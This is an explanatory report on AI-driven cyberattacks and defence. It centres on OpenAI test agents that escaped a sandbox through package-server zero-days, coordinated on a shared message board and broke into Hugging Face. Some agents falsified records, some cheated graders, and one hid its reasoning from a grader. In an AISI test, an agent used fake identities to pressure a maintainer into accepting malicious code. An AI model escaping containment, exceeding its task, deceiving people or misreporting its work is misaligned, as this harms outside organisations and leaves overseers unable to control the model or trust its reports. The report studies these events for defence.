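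Two attackers with the same model can still differ greatly in the access they start with. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The bicycle company could lose its customer records the same way, however well it secures its own login page. GTG-20006 reached some of its targets through companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Models also make such access easier to find. Another ShinyHunters affiliate had a program search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in them.

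An attacker's tolerance for risk affects how much they leave to the model. GTG-1002's operators approved each important stage, so the model could not act unchecked on results it had invented. The operator in Antoniuk's account let the agent run certain potentially destructive commands without asking first. That saves time, but a spy who wants to stay hidden for months has more to lose from a clumsy command than a thief who plans to send a ransom note the next morning. Calling an attack autonomous can hide these choices. Experts called the Taiwan campaign the first fully autonomous attack on a government, but Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month AI driven hacking campaign* (2026) quotes the digital ministry describing it as a hybrid of manual work and agents.

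These changes affect the resentful employee in the bicycle company's table as much as any outsider. The company assumed that the employee would not break into systems they did not understand. The employee already has a motive, a working login and some idea of where the customer records are. If they are willing to risk getting caught, an agent can now supply much of the skill they lacked.

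## Attacks that no person ordered

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target, and OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. But OpenAI had told the agents to exploit flaws in test programs inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no direct internet access. This was part of the ExploitGym benchmark, which OpenAI was running with its usual safeguards off.

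### From a spreadsheet to a break-in

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, during ordinary training tasks. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but it could not reach Google Drive. It could reach a package server, which supplies approved software to other machines, so it tried to break into that server to get online. The attempt failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing protein database. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own.

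Neither task was about security, so both are better evidence than the July attack that an agent doing office work may attack a system that gets in its way, as the bicycle company's price-collecting visitor might. However, these agents were still in training and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its customers' agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get internet access through a flaw in the package server |
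| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
| 27 June | An alert reaches OpenAI's staff, who let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
| 8–9 July | Agents get online again and take over an outsider's rented machine |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
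| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets for its users. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They also downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the benchmark and a similar one.

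### Why the agents chose Hugging Face

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that more agents gave learning how the test was scored as their main reason. Of 100 sampled agents that joined the attack in its peak hour, about 60 gave this reason, and about 30 gave finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts.

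Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete through the flaw they had to exploit. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags that would prove success, but in their written reasoning they assumed that a grader would read the transcript and reject any flag obtained by a shortcut. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags, without searching for clues at Hugging Face.

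The two explanations overlap, since 97 of the 100 agents mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI models for most of the reading and did not have time to check this classification carefully. The difference hardly matters to a defender, because under either explanation the agents chose a target that might help with their task, whereas Herley's attacker chooses one that might pay. The bicycle company can estimate what a criminal would pay for its customer list, but it would have more trouble guessing what an agent might wrongly expect to find there.

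In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls unsanctioned actions like these "genie behavior". The term fits because a genie may grant a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

### Persistence that outlasts a single run

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents. Some of its training tasks had also rewarded cheating. In one of them, an agent found a way to read the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it, and received full credit.

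Harder tasks and larger reasoning budgets made agents more likely to join the message board that had formed on the package server. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. A persistent agent is less likely than a person to give up on impossible work, and OpenAI found that its models often turned to forbidden methods as they kept trying.

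Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. When one found a working login or a new way in, others could use it without repeating the search.

Sharing greatly improves a group's chances. Suppose an attack has m stages, and each of n agents has a probability q of getting through any one stage. An agent working alone must succeed at all of them, which has a probability of qᵐ. If agents share what they gain, each stage needs only one success, and the group gets through with probability

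[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]ᵐ.

If an attack has five stages and each agent has a 10% chance of passing each one, the chance that any of 50 agents working separately finishes is about 0.05%. If the agents share their progress, the group's chance rises to 97%. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, so the real gain from sharing was probably smaller.

Sharing also makes the token budget a weaker limit. The agent that started the main board used up its budget, but it had passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent continued the work and gave assignments to many others.

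Stopping many agents at once was more effective. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped together, including all the main coordinators, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, more than a day before Hugging Face cut off the rest. Shared logins also make agents vulnerable as a group, because revoking one takes it away from every agent that uses it.

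### Ordinary weaknesses and new flaws

The agents used many known techniques. They began the Hugging Face intrusion with logins that people had exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face described what followed as a "standard escalation shape". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) attributes much of the damage to three ordinary configuration mistakes, one of which gave a shared account administrator rights over several clusters. The agents also found a signing key and a network key, left both in use, and copied what the keys gave them access to.

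The agents needed more than leaked passwords to get out of OpenAI's sandbox. They found several zero-days in the package server, including one that gave an ordinary login administrator access. They also found flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. These discoveries are good evidence of creativity.

In one of the unusual combinations, an agent chained two public web services to fetch information it could not request directly. Neither service was broken, and a review of either one alone might well have found nothing to fix. The agents also passed commands through public websites instead of running their own server. As noze notes, this traffic does not trigger alarms that rely on a website's bad reputation.

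### What 163 actions an hour hides

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days. That averages 163 an hour across all the agents, or one every 22 seconds, much slower than GTG-1002's peak of several requests a second. A daily breakdown shows the agents' speed better than this average.

| Day | Recovered actions | Per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
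| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 175 | Leaving the sandbox and preparing the attack |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Breaking in and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Searching internal systems and source code |
| 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 | Copying data and cleaning up |

The rate on 11 July was nearly seven times that of the day before. But 320 actions an hour spread evenly over 41 workers would be only about eight per machine, so an alarm that counts actions on each machine separately might not go off.

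The average of 163 actions an hour also leaves out much of the agents' work, because Hugging Face reconstructed these actions largely from logs on the rented machine that the agents used as a base. Over roughly the same days, the agents posted nearly 600 messages and files an hour to their main board. Dividing the average by the 700 agents doesn't show how often each one acted, both because of the missing work and because the agents ran at different times.

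The actions also varied in importance. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed. Others started programs that kept running commands on their own, so one successful action could matter more than many others.

The agents weren't obviously faster than people at individual steps. According to noze, they had full control of one machine less than four hours after first running code at Hugging Face, and administrator rights over several clusters in less than seven. In Sophos's cases, human attackers took about 3.4 hours to reach the Active Directory server. The comparison is rough because the networks and goals were different. The agents' clearer advantage was that they could try more routes at once.

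### Alerts that did not stop the run

OpenAI had several warnings beforehand. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

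Whether to pause a hacking test after an alert depends on both the chance of a real break-in and how much one would cost. Most alerts from such a test are probably harmless, which makes them easy to dismiss. But if pausing the test costs $10,000 and a break-in at another company would cost $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above one in a thousand.

After the server crashed on 4 July, investigators found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the flaw and brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents reached the internet again by a different route.

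| What the controls assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| An agent with no direct internet access can't get online | Agents went through the package server |
| Agents in separate sandboxes work separately | They exchanged notes on the same server |
| A shared login with few rights does little harm | A zero-day turned it into an administrator's login |
| Activity from a known test is safe to leave running | Agents attacked systems outside the test |

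OpenAI says its controls reflected the threat as it understood it at the time. This reasonably explains the original design, but it explains the response to the 27 June alert less well, because by then staff had evidence that agents were communicating and using the server to reach other systems.

The sandbox also shows how a defender can mistake friction for a hard barrier. A missing network path is a hard barrier, but OpenAI had removed only the direct path. The route through the package server remained, and the agents could do the work needed to find a flaw in it.

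### How Hugging Face found the intruder

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's monitoring software first detected the intrusion. The software uses a language model to sort security signals, and it linked several from the attack. But noze says it did not raise their priority as it should have, and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that it failed to alert the on-call team. The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

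Investigators then had to work out which credentials the agents had stolen. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials. If Hugging Face had stopped there, it might have left the other three quarters valid. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the logs were full of the agents' commentary and benchmark code that looked like malware.

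Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this work (Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze), but their safeguards blocked it. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem when they investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices, until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters.

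Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also avoided sending copies of the stolen logins to a commercial service.

A model's developer can't solve the problem by believing anyone who claims to be a defender, because GTG-1002's operators made that claim and Claude helped them. Developers could check defenders' identities before an emergency, but SANS warns that a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a model that the team has already tested. The bicycle company probably can't run a model as large as GLM-5.2, but it could ask its incident response firm which model the firm would use.

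OpenAI was slower to recognise its own part in the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to revoke some logins it had found in an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible.

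### OpenAI's advice to other defenders

In its report, OpenAI tells organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, follows one path at a time or must stay within human limits on attention and coordination. It also expects criminals to build groups of agents like these on purpose, and calls such attacks a credible near-term threat. The bicycle company's assumption that an attacker follows one or two leads at a time was wrong in this case.

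OpenAI mainly recommends using several independent controls for prevention, detection and response. Suppose three independent controls each stop 90% of attempts. Only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three, but with 700 independent attempts there is about a 50% chance that at least one does. If all three rely on the same package server, one flaw in it may defeat them together. OpenAI also recommends that companies use their own agents to test their defences continually.

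These are sensible measures, but OpenAI describes the incident in terms somewhat generous to both companies. It says the agents defeated "hardened production environments", but much of their progress at Hugging Face came from exposed logins and configuration mistakes. Calling the incident a "critical shift in the security landscape" also draws attention away from an alert that OpenAI staff had investigated two weeks before the break-in.

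Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly, though such a claim is easier to make once investigators know what to look for. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

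### A real software project in an AISI test

AISI found a different failure two weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended. It was testing models on cyber ranges, with the developers' cyber filters turned off and internet access deliberately allowed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

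In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people's vigilance.

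At least 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, must have included such actions. This proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would behave this way, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Difficult tasks seem to have contributed here too. A mistake in some prompts made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its limits. But some agents went beyond those limits even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. It also admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

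Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had switched off the filters and left the agents connected to the internet. That explains how the agents could act, but not why they deceived a stranger. They might have thought everything was simulated. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which a testing partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when it had mistakenly been connected to the real internet.

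When AISI first reported the incident, it could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, for which the evidence was mixed, or how likely such behaviour was outside tests. It planned an independent review with METR.

The agent's beliefs make little difference to a defender. Malicious code that a maintainer accepts does the same damage even if the agent that wrote it thought the environment was simulated.

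Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had grouped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents broke out, Anthropic's had internet access by accident, and AISI's had it on purpose. Martin thought the incidents had a lack of monitoring in common.

Such incidents seem to be rare compared with the number of runs, but with enough agents running, even a rare behaviour will happen regularly. Anthropic searched its records, including 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about. But METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

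### Whether only the autonomy was new

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new in the Hugging Face attack, "not the moves it makes". Hugging Face largely agreed, concluding in its technical account that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A skilled person could have found and used the same flaws.

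This view is mostly right about Hugging Face's own systems, and it leads to useful advice. Limiting what each account can do and keeping keys out of reach would have made the attack much harder, whoever was behind it. The view is less convincing for the escape from OpenAI, which required several zero-days. It fits AISI's case better, because people have long used fake identities to win a maintainer's trust.

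A person could have carried out the attack, but might never have done so. The configuration mistake behind the shared administrator account was years old, according to noze, and the published accounts give no sign that anyone had exploited it before July. Perhaps nobody with the skill had thought Hugging Face worth the effort of trying so many routes. If so, the limits of human attackers had been protecting Hugging Face from its mistake, and that defence has now expired.

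### Adding an attacker with no motive

The bicycle company's threat model lists people who want money, secrets or revenge, but not an agent that is only trying to finish a task. Suppose the company assigns an agent to match returned parts with refunds. The agent starts with a working login, and nobody regards it as an intruder.

| What to write down | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| What could block the task? | The bank's website is down, or a record is missing |
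| What can the agent reach through other software? | Staff email, because the order system sends receipts |
| Where could it leave notes for other agents? | The comments field on each order |
| Who can stop it, and how? | The shift manager, by cancelling its login |

The first answer matters because several of these attacks began with a task that an agent couldn't finish. A company can't foresee every such task, but it can let the agent report failure without treating that as worse than a doubtful success. The second answer has to include indirect routes, since OpenAI's agents got out through a server they had permission to use. If the company's stock agent also reads order comments, what one agent discovers could reach another as instructions.

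The absence of hostile intent provides some protection. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent made every destructive request to its cloud service as a simulation, so nothing was deleted. Some of OpenAI's agents held back for ethical reasons, and at least one refused to join the attack. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part, even though agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The agents had also crashed OpenAI's package server through heavy use alone.

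In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its customer-facing software and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. If 700 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction still leaves about seven, which could share what they find. The company therefore needs limits that hold even if an agent ignores its instructions. It should also keep its logs where its agents can't alter them, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records.

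The threat of prison can't deter an agent the way it may deter a resentful employee, but it might make the agent's owner more careful. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under US computer crime law, and compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. A contract might also make owners more careful. The bicycle company could require any supplier whose agents visit its website to identify them, keep records of what they do and provide a phone number that someone answers on weekends.

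## How a defender could tell that a defence no longer holds

Suppose the bicycle company's staff login page stopped every attacker in 2025. A year later, the page runs the same software with the same settings, and the company's yearly security check repeats the 2025 attacks with the same results. If a new model can now get past the page, the defence no longer holds, but nothing the company checks would show it.

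The monthly block rate may not change either. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month and the company's software has always blocked them all. If one of the 100 now succeeds without setting off an alarm, the software records 99 attempts and 99 blocks, and the manager still sees a block rate of 100%. The company might hear about the theft from its customers months later, or never, if the thief only wanted to read the records.

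### How early each signal warns

A defender can attack the system again whenever a new model appears, watch the live system for a different kind of attacker, or learn from break-ins.

| Signal | Earliest warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retest with each new model | Before criminals have the model, if testers get it first | Attackers unlike the one tested |
| Fake passwords planted as decoys | Minutes after an intruder uses one | Intruders who leave them alone |
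| Changing pace or mix of attacks | Weeks after attackers change | Changes too small to stand out |
| Incidents | After the damage | Break-ins that nobody discovers |

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. But on 22 September, the journalist Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen to match. Exploitation still had not risen to match by 3 November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, *UK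 cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

The laboratory result therefore came about five months before the rise began and seven months before the NCSC announced it, which gave defenders who took it seriously the summer to prepare. This is only one case, and the April test did not predict these particular attacks, because the autumn's attackers often used ARTEX with cheap open models.

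The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. A company that was waiting for an unfamiliar technique would have missed the rise. The pace of attacks is probably better to watch, for example how many different approaches one visitor tries in an hour, or how soon somebody tries a password after it leaks. Even a small company could notice a change. If on average three visitors a month try more than 20 approaches within an hour, and they act independently, ten or more would do so by chance in about one month out of 900.

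Fake passwords can also reveal which defence failed, if the company plants a different one behind each. If somebody uses the one stored on the database server, the extra machines in front of that server did not stop them. An unused password is weaker evidence that nobody got in, since Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in the decoy experiment. If three intruders in ten try the fake password, the company has a 30% chance of noticing the first break-in and a 76% chance of noticing at least one of the first four.

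Incidents are the last warning sign to appear, but a defender may still learn of other organisations' incidents before suffering one. If attackers break in through a certain login page at 1% of the shops that use it each year, the bicycle company would go 100 years on average before its own break-in. An agency that received reports from 10,000 such shops would hear of about 100 cases in the first year.

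### What 300 failures prove

Suppose the company lets a new model attack a copy of the shop 300 times, and every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The company can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most about 1%. For other numbers of attempts, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures.

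The clean result limits p only to 1%, so it doesn't rule out a break-in by an attacker who tries as often as the testers did. By the repeated-attempt formula, an attacker with p at 1% would get in about 95% of the time over 300 tries.

The test budget must therefore exceed the attacker's, usually by a lot. If the attacker gets m tries and the company will accept a chance s of a break-in, then the number of failed tests it needs, with 95% confidence, is

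n = m × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s).

For an attacker with 300 tries, this gives:

| Acceptable chance of a break-in | Failed tests needed | Cost at $20 a test |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | $6,000 |
| 50% | 1,300 | $26,000 |
| 10% | 8,500 | $170,000 |
| 5% | 17,500 | $350,000 |

A bicycle shop won't spend $350,000 on testing, but it can reduce the number of tries an attacker gets. If the login system held an attacker to ten tries, fewer than 600 failed tests would be enough for the 5% row, at a cost of about $12,000. Limiting attempts therefore makes a defence cheaper to test and harder to beat, provided the attacker can't return under another identity.

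Counting how far each attempt got also saves money. On The Last Ones, models completed more and more steps for months before Mythos Preview finished the range. The step count provided a warning with ten runs per model, whereas recording successes alone would have produced only zeros until then.

The evidence is lopsided, because a single verified success proves that the defence can fail, whereas no number of failures proves that it can't.

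### Why a clean retest can mislead

The calculation applies only to attackers like the one tested. The simplest way to get a falsely good result is weak elicitation, a test that doesn't bring out the model's full ability. This may partly explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI, as quoted by Thesis9, calls even the successes on that range "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, also argues that testing models without their tools and scaffolds understates what they can do. Booz Allen sells cyber services, but the university trial supports its claim, since GPT-5 scored almost three times as high in one scaffold as in another.

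The company can check for weak elicitation by planting a known flaw in the copy, such as a default password that a competent attacker would find in an hour. If the agent can't find it, the agent's failure to get past the login page is little evidence that the page is secure.

Testing with a single attacker model is also risky. A tester who used only GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that Zero Energy was secure, until AISI tried the two Astra models. Nor can a tester safely assume that a model which struggles with easy targets will fail on hard ones. Irregular sorts its challenges by difficulty:

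| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. These differences may be noise, but they suggest that human difficulty ratings poorly predict which defence a new model will beat first.

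Some attackers may use models that outsiders can't test. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could not have rehearsed against it. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, but OpenAI offers a more permissive version of the released model only to approved security users. If the bicycle company tested its shop with the ordinary version, the results would partly reflect OpenAI's safeguards rather than the shop's defences.

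The model may also recognise that it is in a test. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The share was higher in some scenarios, including tasks that gave the model a lot of autonomy, as a simulated attack does.

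A model that considers the possibility doesn't necessarily hold back, and it might even attack more freely if it thinks nobody real can be harmed. If it did hold back in a random 29% of the company's 300 runs, only 213 would be real attempts, and the limit on p would rise only slightly, from 1% to 1.4%. The error would be serious if the copy of the shop looked so artificial that the model recognised it every time, because all 300 failures would then be worthless as evidence.

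Transcripts may not show whether a model is holding back. In one training episode, Mythos Preview reasoned about hiding its actions from the grader but left that reasoning out of its written notes. Anthropic found it by examining the inside of the model with tools that the defender's security tester won't have. A planted weakness helps here too, because a model that ignores a flaw it has exploited elsewhere may be holding back.

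### From a frontier result to a date

A test of the best closed model can give other defenders a rough deadline. GPT-6 Astra existed by September 2026. Epoch AI's Lee and Barry estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by six to seven months, so criminals might have a comparable model, whose use no developer monitors, in March or April 2027.

The date changes considerably depending on which lag is used. Epoch AI has also published estimates of the lag in general ability, which were about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

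| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Comparable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 months | Epoch AI, general ability | December 2026 to January 2027 |
| 6–7 months | Lee and Barry, hacking | March to April 2027 |
| 10 months | AISI, longest lag it measured in 2025 | July 2027 |

The hacking figure is the most relevant, but it averages many skills, and a defence may depend on just one. Kimi K3 was only three months behind on The Last Ones, but NIST, the US standards agency, found it well behind the best models at exploiting browser flaws. A model beating a cyber range in April could therefore be a poor guide to when one will beat a browser protection. Other measures give longer delays. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models*, METR rated a Chinese open model from November 2025 level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about nine months older.

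The past lag of open models behind closed ones also doesn't show whether open models will match a sudden jump. AISI warned of this in its own estimate, which compared open models with closed ones from before Mythos Preview. It added that its set-up probably understated the open models' capabilities slightly, which would make the true gap shorter.

Criminals may not need to wait for an open model. The NCSC says some already buy access to commercial models through illegal resellers. But attackers don't use every ability as soon as it exists. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that adoption depends on whether a tool cuts costs, allows more attacks at once, needs little expertise and avoids detection. A model could match GPT-6 Astra in March and still be too expensive or awkward for most criminals until the summer.

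Forecasts made before the frontier result are even less certain. When AISI cut its estimated doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7, the forecast time for an eightfold increase fell from 24 months to about 14. Newer models have since beaten that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The bicycle company should treat such a date as the latest day on which to test again, and shouldn't assume that it is safe until then.

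### End dates in cryptography

Cryptographers have the longest experience of retiring defences on schedule. NIST told US agencies to stop using SHA-1, a method for producing digital fingerprints of files, in new digital signatures after 2013. More than three years after that deadline, in 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Many websites had kept using SHA-1 after the deadline. NIST has set a deadline of the end of 2030 for removing the remaining uses.

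This works because cryptographers can estimate how many calculations an attack needs and compare that with the price of computing. They had also known since 2005 that breaking SHA-1 took less work than its designers intended. Nobody can calculate how many tokens a language model needs to get past a login page, and the number may fall by a factor of ten when a new model comes out. The company can still write down an end date when it installs a defence, but the date will be a guess and should be much sooner than one a cryptographer would set.

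### Scores and patch deadlines

Defenders can track the risk from known flaws with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which is run by FIRST, an association of incident response teams. Every day, it estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. The estimates are based on past exploitation, so they can't reflect a new kind of attacker until it has attacked someone. The system covers only catalogued flaws, so defenders can't use it to assess the risk from zero-days or a weak login page.

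Governments have begun to shorten patch deadlines partly because of AI. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding order to US civilian agencies, warns that attackers' use of AI may leave less time between a patch and its exploitation. It replaces a more uniform approach with one based on risk, as CISA announced in June (2026). Four questions set the deadline:

- Can anyone on the internet reach the machine?
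- Has somebody already exploited the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate every step?
- Does the attacker gain total control?

If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether an intruder has already used it. The check is useful because a patch does not remove an intruder who has already got in.

The answer to the third question can go out of date, like any other assumption about attackers. A flaw that took human judgement to exploit in 2025 may be exploitable by a fully automated attack a year later. CISA publishes the answers for each flaw, so it would have to revisit old answers as models improve. This may be one reason to agree with Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws and expects three-day deadlines to be common.

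Agencies have 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, chose the same date for its matching rules, so it is too early to judge the results. In 2025, before the directive, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If attacks begin one day after a fix comes out, an organisation that takes 43 days to apply it is exposed for 42 days, compared with two days for an organisation that takes three.

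Beardsley doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA directive highlights risk based vulnerability management*, called the deadline "extremely aggressive" and noted that it assumes a fix already exists. Attackers may also have a working exploit before the three days begin. In the Firefox experiment in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), the exploits were ready before users could install the fixes. No deadline for installing updates can close that gap, so the software's maker has to ship fixes sooner.

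### Thresholds and conditions for review

AI developers publish another kind of warning when a model crosses a capability threshold in their safety frameworks. OpenAI reported in its system card of 17 November that both GPT-6.2 models met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and AISI's results supported the rating. One criterion for that threshold is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target.

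A threshold gives every defender the same signal at the same time, but the signal is coarse. It doesn't show whether the model could get into the bicycle company's shop. The developer also decides when to test and how to judge the result, though an outside test such as AISI's reduces that concern. "Critical" is OpenAI's top level, so a much stronger model next year would not cross another cyber threshold unless OpenAI added one.

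The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) drew on AISI's Zero Energy results to tell all organisations that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks they face. That is a good reason to test defences again, but each organisation still has to work out which of its own defences this progress affects.

A safety case makes that easier. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it can state the conditions under which someone must review it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili want AI developers to rely less on tests before release and more on live monitoring and repeated authorisation. They note that the most worrying behaviour in Mythos Preview appeared only during later monitored use inside Anthropic. The bicycle company's systems are much simpler, but the same approach would suit its login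 page:

| Part of the case | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A stolen password alone does not give access to customer records |
| Evidence | 600 failed attacks on a copy of the shop in December 2026 |
| Attacker tested | Exact model version, scaffold and token budget |
| Assumption | An attacker gets at most ten tries |
| Review if | A stronger model appears, an open-weight model matches the one tested, or anyone uses a fake password |
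| Review by | 1 March 2027 at the latest |

The assumption about ten tries matters as much as the test, because 600 failures would be far too few if an attacker could try 300 times. If the company later changes its lock-out rule, the case no longer holds, even if models have not improved.

Continuous automated testing is meant to catch such changes. OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face attack that "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." Staff make mistakes, and several changes that look harmless can in combination open a gap. The continual testing that OpenAI recommends catches gaps that the defender opens by accident, but it keeps up with better attackers only if the testing agent improves too. A company that runs the same agent every night for two years could get a clean report each time and still be vulnerable to newer attackers. The testing agents also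 need tight limits, since OpenAI's agents were taking part in a security test when they attacked Hugging Face.

### Cost, tired staff and false confidence

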